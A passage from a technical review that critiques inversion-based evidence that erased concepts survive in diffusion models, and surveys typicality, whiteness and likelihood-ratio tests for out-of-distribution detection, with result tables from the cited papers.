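Rusanovsky and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that the reference images are more likely than the concept images, but this holds only if the concept images have the higher NLLs. In the supplement's plots for the unmodified model, the NLLs of recovered noise run roughly from 21,000 to 23,000, below the typical 23,248, and the one intact church image with a published value had an NLL of 23,050. If most of the church images also fall below the typical value, their recovered noise has a higher probability density than that of the reference images, and a ratio of 2 means the opposite of the intended interpretation.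 The raw NLLs for each set would show whether this is the case.

### The shuffled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues considered the objection that inversion is too powerful to test memory, and ran a small control. They cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. They then reconstructed the shuffled picture and put its patches back in order.

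The reassembled picture still somewhat resembled a church. Its similarity to the word "church", as measured by the image-and-text network CLIP, was 0.29, only about 10 per cent below the original's 0.32. But a separate classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

Both of the paper's own scores were worse for the shuffled picture than for the original. The NLL of the recovered noise rose from 23.05K, about 2.2 standard deviations below the typical value, to 23.89K, about 7.1 above it. The PSNR of the shuffled picture was 15 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 per cent of the brightness range. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as evidence that the analysis gives coherent results, since an unnatural picture received a lower likelihood and a poorer reconstruction.

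The result shows that inversion with these settings can fail and that the scores can reflect the failure. This is useful because an exact inversion would have reconstructed the shuffled picture perfectly. The result is also evidence that not every input passes the check.

But we can't tell from a single picture how often this happens. The NLLs in the EraseDiff example have a standard deviation of 335 to 486 nats across images, so the change of 840 nats is large but not extraordinary. Testing several dozen shuffled pictures would show whether the shift is reliable.

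Shuffling destroys the church, but it also puts sharp edges between patches and breaks up smooth areas such as the sky, so a score that followed only texture would change too. Shuffling pictures of kitchens or dogs and scoring them under the same model could separate the two effects. If their NLLs also rose by about 840 nats, the rise would not be specific to churches. Repeating the test on the unmodified model would show whether erasure affects the result.

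The size of the shift is also less informative when converted to a relative distance, which would not distinguish a shuffled church from an intact one. The shuffled picture is 642 nats from the typical NLL, and the whole set of intact church pictures is 643 nats from it under the unmodified model. With the reference distances of the various church-erased models, the shuffled picture would have a ratio of roughly 1.3 to 2.4, a range that includes the intact churches' ratios of 1.78 to 2.17.

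The low PSNR did reveal the problem. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that when a reconstruction differs from the input, the NLL measures the likelihood of the reconstruction, not the input. Reconstruction quality was therefore the more reliable signal in the one case where the check flagged a problem. But the face models discussed earlier reconstructed unfamiliar doodles at about 32 dB, so a PSNR threshold would not have caught those.

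### The densest noise makes poor pictures

The supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* directly tests whether noise with higher probability density gives better images. Rusanovsky and colleagues took one random noise vector, changed only its length, and generated an image from each version with the prompt "cat".

| Norm of the noise vector | 0 | 100 | 128 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
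| NLL | 15K | 20K | 23.2K | 26.3K | 31.2K |

The zero vector produced a poor picture despite having the lowest NLL. Rusanovsky and colleagues explain that the model almost never receives such short vectors in training. They therefore measure how far a vector's NLL lies from the NLLs of random draws, rather than using the NLL as an absolute score. This avoids favoring the vector with the highest probability density, but it does not make the score more sensitive to content.

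In a second test, Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from noise with an NLL of about 80 million, a vector roughly 100 times longer than a typical draw. Inverting that picture returned noise with an NLL of about 24K, only some 8 standard deviations above the typical value. The reconstruction had a PSNR of 19.64 dB, which they consider poor. Here too, the low PSNR indicates a problem, while the NLL looks fairly ordinary. The NLL of recovered noise applies only to the vector that inversion found, which may be nothing like the vector that made the picture.

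### The settings move the ratio more than erasure does

The number of refinements ReNoise makes at each step strongly affects the NLL. In the supplement's plots, which cover up to 50 refinements, the NLL drops sharply past a certain number. For the unmodified model, the plotted range is about 2,000 nats, roughly three times the distance between the church images and the noise prior.

More refinements did not always improve the inversion. For one church picture, five refinements gave a PSNR of 26.3 dB and ten gave 16.9 dB, although the recovered noise had a higher density with ten. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose five because it gave accurate reconstructions and NLLs that they could still analyse. That choice is sensible for reconstruction, but it means that the NLL depends on the number of refinements as well as on the image and the model.

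They also repeated parts of the analysis with other methods. One was null-text inversion, which improves the reconstruction by adjusting the empty prompt used in guidance. For Flux, a larger model with a different architecture, they used RF-Inversion. In another experiment, they looked for many different noise vectors that reproduce the same picture. The unmodified models show how much these choices matter, because erasure can't have caused any change in their ratios.

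| Concept | Main experiment | Many vectors per picture | Null-text inversion | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.37 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Church | 2.06 | 2.94 | | |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 0.24 | | 0.59 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.03 | | |
| Tench | 0.52 | 1.46 | | |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 4.89 | | |

Parachutes have the highest ratio in the main experiment but the lowest in the search for many vectors, and the ratio for tench rises from below 1 to above 1. The search for many vectors used only five images per concept, so the choice of images may account for some of the change. Either way, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between an erased model and the original is small compared with the changes that the images and the procedure can cause.

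The published tables give no confidence intervals, but differences between the 2024 preprint by Rusanovsky and colleagues and the final supplement give a rough idea of the uncertainty. AdvUnlearn's ratio for churches fell from 2.02 in the preprint to 1.90 in the supplement, and its ratio for Van Gogh rose from 1.33 to 1.54. The other methods' ratios stayed the same.

The many-vector experiment gives the strongest sign that the measure might respond to erasure. ESD had a higher ratio than the unmodified model for five of the six concepts and the same ratio for nudity. For churches, the concept images' squared distance rose from 257.9K to 456.1K, while the reference images' rose only from 87.6K to 102.0K. A working measure should produce this pattern after a partly successful erasure. But in the main experiment, ESD lowered the church images' distance from 413.7K to 347.7K. Repeating the experiment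 with more images could show whether the effect is real.

For one picture of a garbage truck, Rusanovsky and colleagues recovered 1,000 distinct noise vectors with an ESD model that had supposedly lost the concept. They suspect that many more exist, and argue that fully erasing a concept may therefore be intractable. But the unmodified model's vectors were about as far apart as the erased models' vectors, so this experiment lacks the same control as before. A model that had never learned about garbage trucks might also have many such vectors.

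### Later work on erased models

Several later papers use inversion to study erasure, but they judge the result differently. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues cite Rusanovsky and colleagues' work among the methods that bring erased concepts back, but do not use the relative distance. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that some models regain an erased concept quickly, while others need much more retraining.

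*M-ErasureBench* tests whether an erased concept reappears when generation starts from noise recovered from a picture of it. Depending on the version of the test, either the erased model or a standard model with the same architecture inverts the picture. The prompts range from an empty one to one that names the concept. The stated reason for the test is that the recovered noise "inherently preserves concept-related information".

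That justification makes sense if the aim is to find out whether an editing tool could put unwanted content back into a picture. It is a problem for the inversion claim, because the information about the concept may have come from the supplied picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues also start with a picture of the concept and full access to the model's weights, and they state that they are not proposing an attack. Their results show that the erased models can return such a picture from noise of roughly ordinary length. To tell whether the models still contain the concept, we would need to know what a model without it would have done.

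## Can a typicality test make the check usable?

A typicality test rejects images whose likelihood is either too high or too low. It seems like a natural fix for the check, because images of house numbers and blurred faces get higher likelihoods than familiar photographs. The relative distance used on the erased models loosely applied the same idea to recovered noise.

### Comparing a batch with the training images

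Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a statistical test. For a batch of $M$ images, the test computes the gap

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m)\;-\;\hat H\,\right|$$

where $\hat H$ estimates the model's entropy, the average NLL of its own samples. One can estimate the entropy by generating images and averaging their NLLs, but Nalisnick and colleagues detected unfamiliar images markedly better when they averaged over the training images instead.

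They set the threshold by bootstrapping. They drew many random batches of size $M$ from familiar images held out of training, computed the gap for each, and took the 99th percentile, so about one familiar batch in a hundred should fail. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that failed. NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces.

| Model (training images) | Unfamiliar images | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
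|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow (CIFAR-10) | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow (ImageNet) | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow (FashionMNIST) | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow (FashionMNIST) | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN (FashionMNIST) | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With batches of ten images, the test detects the house numbers that raw likelihood failed to detect, and the false alarm rate on familiar batches stayed at 5 per cent or below throughout. But larger batches do not always help. The PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and clothing overlap almost completely, so the test rejects letters no more often than it should reject clothing. For a Glow trained on CelebA faces, the gap was smaller for CIFAR-10 photographs than for new faces, so any threshold that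 rejects the photographs also rejects the faces.

The test also fails on CIFAR-100. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues find this unsurprising because they regard CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100. But the two datasets show different kinds of object, and a claim about concepts depends on that distinction.

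*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains how such failures can arise. A typicality test compares the average NLL of unfamiliar images with the entropy of the familiar images. That average NLL is the unfamiliar images' entropy plus their KL divergence from the model. Unfamiliar images can be simpler than the familiar ones, which lowers the entropy, and also match the model poorly, which raises the KL divergence. If the two effects cancel, the test doesn't flag the unfamiliar images.

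### Why one image is so much harder than ten

Averaging over a batch reduces the random variation between images but not a consistent shift. Suppose the NLLs of familiar images follow a normal distribution, and those of unfamiliar images have the same spread but a mean 1.7 standard deviations lower. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would then reject 19 per cent of single unfamiliar images, 43 per cent of pairs and 99.7 per cent of batches of ten. The last two figures are close to the results for house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model.

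Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) measured how well the test ranks single images in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.064 with raw likelihood to 0.870 with the typicality score. An AUROC of 0.87 can still mean that the test misses most unfamiliar images when false alarms have to be rare. On CIFAR-100, the typicality score's AUROC was only 0.548.

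On upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.501, about what guessing would give. An upside-down horse has the same colours, edges and smooth areas as an upright one, and the typicality score uses no information about the picture beyond what the likelihood captures.

An inversion claim about one photograph has to rely on a single-image test. For a claim about a concept such as churches, researchers can collect many pictures and test them as a batch. But the test assumes that a familiar batch is a random sample of everything the model learned, and a batch of churches is not. Suppose a model has learned churches well, but their average NLL is half a standard deviation above the average for all its training images. With 100 church pictures, that shift is five times the standard deviation of a batch average, and the test rejects about 99 per cent of such batches.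 A large batch makes the test sensitive to any difference between churches and the average picture, including how much sky they contain.

### Is the model wrong, or the idea of likelihood?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects the reasoning behind typicality tests. It argues that images of house numbers get high likelihoods because the model has estimated the distribution of photographs badly.

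Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality requires the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs to be able to produce house numbers, since it assumes that house numbers have a high density under that distribution. But nobody expects to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, however many samples they take. If the two kinds of image could overlap, no method could separate them perfectly, and a worse model could detect outliers better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this last point by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitting a second Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, yet its likelihoods separated faces from the samples better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

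They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For long sequences of flips of a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 per cent heads and excludes the all-heads sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, because all heads is more likely than any particular typical sequence. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore do not explain why a test should reject all heads.

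*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already blamed the failures of raw likelihood on badly specified models. In its one-dimensional example, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), however, argues against treating these failures as unequivocal evidence of a badly calibrated model, because its outlier test works well with the same kinds of model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem hold that even a perfect model could rank simple images too high, but they concede that poor fit may be part of the cause.

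The best reply to Zhang and colleagues is that an inversion claim is about the model, not the true distribution of photographs. A diffusion model's ODE gives every image a positive density, so the overlap they find implausible in the data does exist in the model. The model can wrongly assign house numbers a high density and still almost never generate them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the model's typical set. They also explain why the test can work on their own account. If a model wrongly gives some unfamiliar images too high a density, those images lie farther from the training average than new familiar images do.

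However, the best-performing version of the test took its reference value from training images, not from the model's samples. The two would agree if the model were perfect, but a real model's samples differ from its training images. The published detection rates therefore measure how well the test recognises images unlike the training set, whereas an inversion claim needs a test for images unlike those the model generates.

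The reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any test statistic computed from a single image, there are unfamiliar distributions that the test cannot distinguish from the familiar one, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. In their example, the familiar data are points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and each point $(x_1,x_2)$ is moved to a point $(z,z)$ on the diagonal at the same distance from the centre. All the points now lie on a line, but the distribution of their densities under the original Gaussian has not changed, so neither a likelihood test nor a typicality test based on likelihood can detect the move.

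### Testing the recovered noise instead of the image

The typicality tests so far have used the full image log-likelihood. Testing whether the recovered noise looks like a draw from the noise prior avoids computing the volume term, but it can give a different result.

Nalisnick and colleagues tried both. Their "annulus method", adapted from Choi and colleagues, compares only the norm of the recovered noise with the value expected under the prior. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 19 per cent of SVHN batches of ten, while the test on image log-likelihood rejected 100 per cent. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, it rejected no MNIST batches of any size, but it rejected 96 per cent of NotMNIST batches of two, compared with 8 per cent for the log-likelihood test. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the volume term holds information that the annulus method cannot use.

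A norm test misses a great deal. The vector of ones is flat but has a typical norm, though a simple histogram of its values would reveal the problem. We can build an example that is harder to detect from the noise of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has four channels of 64 by 64 values. We divide each channel into two-by-two blocks, draw one Gaussian number for each of the 4,096 blocks, and copy it to all four positions. We then rescale the whole vector slightly so that its norm is exactly 128.

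Its NLL is then exactly the typical 23,248 nats, and the histogram of its values also looks Gaussian. But in practice the prior never produces such a vector. The blocks contain 8,192 separate pairs of horizontal neighbours, and independent draws would agree to within 0.01 in every pair with probability about $10^{-18{,}400}$. As with the points on the diagonal, copying values keeps the norm but destroys the independence.

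Catching this vector requires a whiteness test, which checks whether different coordinates are uncorrelated. The simplest version averages the product of each value and its right-hand neighbour. A draw from this prior has 16,128 such pairs, so the average should be near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. An average of 0.05 would be more than six standard deviations away. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* similarly applies statistical tests for time series to sequences built from the data.

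A whiteness test can work on a single image because each vector contains thousands of pairs of entries. This would make it well suited to checking inversion claims, but inversion itself introduces correlations between entries.

### Inversion puts correlations into the noise

The correlations that Staniszewski and colleagues found in recovered noise vary widely between models. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations within patches of 8 by 8 positions. True noise scores about 0.04 on this measure. Recovered noise scored 0.045 for a latent diffusion model of faces, 0.155 for SDXL, and 0.498 for DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works on pixels.

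The problem is worst in plain areas of the image. For the face model, the average error in the recovered noise was 0.13 there and 0.03 elsewhere.

Staniszewski and colleagues trace the cause to the approximation that DDIM inversion makes at each step. To isolate its effect, they started each inversion step from the exact array saved during generation and measured that step's error, averaged over 4,000 images. They found that the network's noise predictions varied too little in the early steps, which also cause most of the error in plain areas. They link this to earlier studies, which found that the path from image to noise curves very sharply near the clean image.

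Better inversion methods do not reliably remove the correlations. The table shows results for 2,000 pictures generated by SDXL, with about the same number of network evaluations for each method. The correlation for true noise is higher here than before, so the figures in this table should be compared only with each other.

| Method | Correlation | PSNR of reconstruction (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| True noise | 0.08 | |
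| DDIM inversion | 0.16 | 27.58 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.15 | 27.35 |
| ReNoise, 25 steps, two refinements each | 0.14 | 24.81 |
| Second-order DPM-Solver, reversed | 0.09 | 24.76 |
| DDIM, first 4% of steps replaced by random noising | 0.09 | 25.68 |

Pix2Pix-Zero and ReNoise both include a term that discourages correlated noise, yet they barely improve on DDIM. Rusanovsky and colleagues used ReNoise on the erased models, so a whiteness test would probably have rejected much of the noise they recovered, regardless of the effect of erasure.

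SDXL generated all of these pictures from ordinary noise, but the noise recovered by DDIM inversion would fail a whiteness test. An image can therefore fail the test because of inversion error alone.

The last row of the table shows that the same test can be made easier to pass. Replacing the first 4 per cent of steps with random noising brings the correlation almost down to that of true noise. For the image generator DiT, this change also reduced the KL divergence between recovered noise and a Gaussian from 0.0116 to 0.0003, while the average reconstruction error rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. Replacing every step would turn any image into nearly pure random noise, which would pass the test but be useless for reconstruction.

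### Why unfamiliar images cannot all map to ordinary noise

Even if the inversion were exact, a good flow would not turn every kind of image into Gaussian noise, as a short calculation shows.

Let $F$ be the invertible map from image to noise. Let $q_X$ be the distribution of some collection of images and $q_Z$ the distribution of their recovered noise. Let $p_X$ be the model's distribution of images and $p_Z$ the noise prior. The change-of-variables formula applies to both pairs:

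$$q_X(x)=q_Z(F(x))\,\lvert\det J_F(x)\rvert,\qquad p_X(x)=p_Z(F(x))\,\lvert\det J_F(x)\rvert$$

Here $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, and its determinant measures how much the map stretches space. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the stretching, so the ratio $q/p$ is the same at an image as at its noise vector. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the collection gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_X\,\|\,p_X)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_Z\,\|\,p_Z)$$

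The noise vectors recovered from a collection of images differ in distribution from the Gaussian prior by exactly as much as the images differ from the model's output. If doodles differ from a face model's output, for example, their noise vectors, taken together, must also differ from the prior.

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,020 more bits per image for house numbers than a Glow trained on house numbers. The KL divergence of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 model must be at least about that large, and so must the divergence of their recovered noise from a Gaussian. Yet the annulus method rejected only 9 per cent of house-number pairs under a CIFAR-10 Glow, because hardly any of this divergence showed in the length of the noise.

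Splitting the divergence shows where the rest can hide:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_Z\,\|\,p_Z)=\mathbb E_{q_Z}[\mathrm{NLL}(z)]-H(q_Z)$$

The norms of the recovered vectors determine the average NLL but not the entropy $H(q_Z)$, which falls when the vectors share some pattern. A collection can therefore have a typical average NLL and still be far from Gaussian because its vectors are too similar.

The result applies only to whole collections. A single noise vector has no KL divergence, and the prior gives every vector some density. The noise certainly contains the difference between doodles and faces, but there is no formula for determining which statistic will reveal it or whether one image is enough.

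### Do diffusion models have prior holes?

The same reasoning tests the claim by Ramachandran and colleagues that diffusion models have no prior holes. They define a hole as a region with probability at least $\delta$ under the noise prior but at most $\epsilon$ under the distribution of noise recovered from images, where $\epsilon < \delta$.

Their argument is based on the random forward process. The noise it produces holds almost no information about the original image, so a model cannot use it to reconstruct a doodle accurately. Accurate reconstruction relies on deterministic inversion, and the conclusion does not hold for that process.

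Suppose the face model generates faces 99 per cent of the time, and that a collection of doodles contains no faces. Let $S$ be the set of noise vectors from which the deterministic sampler generates a face. Under exact inversion, a doodle's noise vector regenerates the doodle, so it lies outside $S$. $S$ is therefore a prior hole for doodles, and its probability under the prior is 0.99.

This is consistent with the result from Zhu and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the noise recovered by a dog model. The classifier could tell dogs from other domains, which it could not have done if all of them produced the same Gaussian noise. Ramachandran and colleagues' claim can hold for images distributed exactly like the model's own output, but their experiments were about images with a different distribution.

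### Combining several statistics

If one statistic misses the difference, a test can use several. Morningstar and colleagues' density of states estimator computes a few statistics for every training image, fits a smooth density or a one-class classifier to the results, and rejects a new image if its combination of values is rare. For Glow, the statistics were the log-likelihood, its prior term and its volume term.

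The method helps because an image's total can be typical even when the terms that make it up are not. Suppose familiar images have prior terms near −4,000 nats and volume terms near −3,000, while unfamiliar ones have prior terms near −4,500 and volume terms near −2,500. Both totals are about −7,000, so a typicality test on the total can't tell the groups apart, but a test that looks at the two terms separately easily can. Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in the CelebA model on which the original test had failed.

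| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar images | Typicality of likelihood alone | Three statistics, smooth density | Three statistics, one-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

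These AUROCs are for single images, so the gains matter for inversion claims. The probability-flow ODE gives the same three statistics for diffusion models. The split between the prior and volume terms depends on the noising process, but this is not a problem when the test uses the same process for every image. The disappointing row is CIFAR-100, where three statistics are hardly better than one at telling apart similar photographs of different objects.

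Heng and colleagues measure the whole path from image to noise, recording at each step of DDIM inversion how large the network's noise prediction is and how quickly it is changing. They then fit a density to these values for the familiar images and reject new images whose values are rare. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the size of the predictions gave an AUROC of 0.856 and their rate of change gave 0.965, compared with 0.091 for the ELBO.

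Their theoretical motivation is a formula for the KL divergence between two image distributions. In the formula, each distribution follows its own ODE, so that both end in the same Gaussian. In practice they run every collection through a single model, and a single exact flow cannot send two different collections to the same Gaussian.

Using a single model is convenient for detecting unfamiliar images, but it makes the method a poor check on inversion, because the score measures resemblance to the reference images rather than what the generator has learned. In these tests the network was trained on ImageNet, and whichever collection supplied the reference values counted as familiar. Either CIFAR-10 or SVHN could be the familiar collection without any change to the network.

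### What a pass and a fail allow one to conclude

A two-sided typicality test on the norm would reject one negative control that scores well on raw density, the network that always predicts zero noise. For a compressed image whose values have a variance near 1, this network returns a vector with a norm of about 9, where 128 is typical.

A failure on other images is harder to interpret. Recovered noise that fails a whiteness test does not look like an ordinary draw from the prior, but the model may still be able to generate the image, because even SDXL's own pictures can fail from inversion error alone.

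A fairer test would take its reference values from inverted images instead of from the prior. Researchers could generate pictures with the model, invert them with the same solver, steps and prompt settings as the photograph, and check whether the photograph's result falls outside their range. Inversion error would then affect both the photograph and the generated pictures. The generated pictures should also match the photograph in smoothness, since a parachute against a clear sky will produce more correlated noise than a crowded street. If the photograph still failed, it would differ from the model's output in some way that the statistic measures. The difference might come from camera noise or file compression, so photographs of other subjects with similar skies and processing would have to pass before anyone attributed the failure to the concept.

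A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. It means that the chosen statistics did not distinguish the image from the reference images, and the same statistics also do not detect when a photograph is upside down or shows a class of object the model never saw. If churches have been erased from a model, a church image that passes is evidence that the concept survived only if church images fail under a model that never learned them. The test should also use the same noise vector as the reconstruction, and the reconstruction's PSNR should be reported with the result, because any image will pass if enough random noise is added.

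## Can a likelihood ratio make the check usable?

Typicality tests still rely on a single model's likelihood, which mostly reflects an image's texture and smoothness. A likelihood ratio divides one density by another at the same image, so anything that affects both densities equally cancels. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

A likelihood ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same stretching factor. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 under one model, while a second model has density $2x$, which is higher for brighter pixels. At a brightness of 0.9, the two densities are 1 and 1.8. Storing the square of the brightness instead changes them to about 0.56 and 1, but the second is still 1.8 times the first.

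The two models in the ratio must use the same coordinates. An erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 shares the original's autoencoder, so the scaling of the compressed values cancels in their ratio. It would not cancel for a model with a different autoencoder, because that model's density is defined over a different space.

The cancellation works for any pair of densities, so it doesn't help us choose the second density, which determines what the ratio measures.

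### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to remove the part of the likelihood that comes from an image's background. They assumed that an image has a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, and that the two are independent. They then trained a second model with the same architecture on damaged copies of the training images, in which they had replaced a random share of the pixel values. If the damage destroys the content but leaves the background statistics intact, the background cancels:

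$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. Both were PixelCNN++ networks, which predict an image one pixel at a time. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, so MNIST digits, which are mostly black, received high likelihoods. The ratio raised the AUROC on these digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN house numbers from 0.095 to 0.930.

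The method works only if the background model's training images are damaged by the right amount. If the damage is too slight, the background model still learns the images' content, and if it is too heavy, the background statistics are lost too. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using a separate set of unfamiliar images, which someone checking an inversion claim may not have.

The ratio also performed much worse on bacterial DNA, where the familiar classes were discovered before 2011 and the unfamiliar ones after 2016. It raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, and the AUROC tended to be lower for bacteria genetically closer to the familiar classes. Inversion claims are similarly hard to check when an unlearned concept closely resembles learned ones.

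Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the second model with a file compressor. They had found that an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model had a correlation below −0.9 across their datasets. File size alone would therefore detect unfamiliar images about as well, or as badly, as likelihood. Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the NLL, both in bits per dimension:

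$$S(x)=\mathrm{NLL}(x)-L(x)$$

A high score marks an image as unfamiliar. The score is a log-likelihood ratio because the compressor's code length acts as a second NLL. An image of a house number gets a low NLL from the model but also a short code from the compressor, so its low NLL no longer makes it look familiar.

### What later tests found

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, criticised both corrections. They argued that not every image splits well into background and content, and that random damage has no principled justification. They also considered a file compressor less transparent than an explicit model of local detail. They therefore trained a second model that predicts each pixel only from neighbours within three rows or columns, and divided the full model's likelihood by this local model's.

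Their experiment also tests the idea that local detail dominates likelihood. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, the local model, which ignores everything beyond the nearest pixels, needed 3.25 bits per dimension. The full model needed 3.12, only 4 per cent fewer. On house numbers, both models needed 2.13. The larger structure that the full model had learned from CIFAR-10 photographs gave it no advantage on house numbers, so the ratio can separate the two collections.

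*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* gets both quantities from one diffusion model. Its score is the average denoising loss at low noise levels, which depends heavily on fine detail, minus the average over all levels. The score is only loosely a likelihood ratio because the paper uses absolute errors instead of squared ones and gives more weight to high noise levels.

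The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood alone | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.582 |
| Glow, minus compressed size | 0.950 | 0.863 | 0.736 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood alone | 0.083 | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| PixelCNN++, minus compressed size | 0.929 | 0.776 | 0.535 |
| PixelCNN++, background model | 0.930 | | |
| PixelCNN, local model | 0.969 | 0.949 | |
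| Diffusion model, low noise minus all noise | 0.964 | | |

Every correction fixes the failure on house numbers. CIFAR-100 is still difficult, and the 0.736 for Glow is inflated because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the photographs the model was trained on. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 against the same training photographs, instead of the expected 0.5, so part of the 0.736 reflects the difference between training images and new ones. With PixelCNN++, the correction even lowered the AUROC on TinyImageNet, another collection of varied photographs, from 0.642 to 0.589.

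The local-model paper left out CIFAR-100 on the grounds that some of that dataset's classes duplicate CIFAR-10's. It took most of the competing scores from earlier papers, so it doesn't test them independently. Its CelebA figures for the compressor score, 0.736 and 0.535, match Serrà and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100, not the 0.863 and 0.776 they reported for CelebA. So the local model's lead on faces is smaller than the paper suggests.

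The diffusion result also needs caution. The uncorrected loss already had an AUROC of 0.941, so the subtraction added little. But according to the paper, CIFAR-10 photographs had a higher loss than house numbers across the noise levels. That should give an AUROC below 0.5, unless the paper treated a high loss as a sign of familiarity. The MNIST result, where the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000, does not have this problem.

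### Three ratios for an inversion claim

A researcher who inverts a picture of a church usually wants to know more than whether the picture resembles the training set. Three other ratios bear more directly on questions about concepts. Here $z_0$ is the compressed image, $c$ is its caption and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt.

| Name | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ratio | $\log p(z_0\mid c)-\log p(z_0\mid\varnothing)$ | Does the text account for the image? |
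| Erasure ratio | $\log p_{\text{before}}(z_0\mid c)-\log p_{\text{after}}(z_0\mid c)$, minus the average of the same difference on reference images | Did erasure make this image less likely than it made other images? |
| Held-out ratio | $\log p_{\text{with}}(z_0\mid c)-\log p_{\text{without}}(z_0\mid c)$ | Did training on the concept make this image more likely? |

The held-out ratio and the prompt ratio can differ, because a model might learn to draw churches without connecting them to the word "church". Its held-out ratio for a church would then be high, while its prompt ratio would be near zero. Erasure that only broke the connection to the word would lower the prompt ratio but leave the model's knowledge of churches intact.

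### Estimating a ratio from denoising errors

Researchers can estimate all three ratios without inversion, from the denoising errors in the ELBO, the lower bound on the log-likelihood. For the prompt ratio, the software draws a noise level and a noise vector $\epsilon$, makes one noisy array $z_t$, and runs the network on it twice, with and without the caption. The constants in the two bounds cancel, which leaves

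$$\tfrac12\int_0^T\left|\frac{d\lambda_t}{dt}\right|\mathbb E_\epsilon\Bigl[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2\Bigr]dt$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, as before. The result is positive if the caption helps the network predict the noise. For the other two ratios, two different networks receive the same noisy array and the same caption. They must share an autoencoder and a noising process, or the array will not mean the same thing to both.

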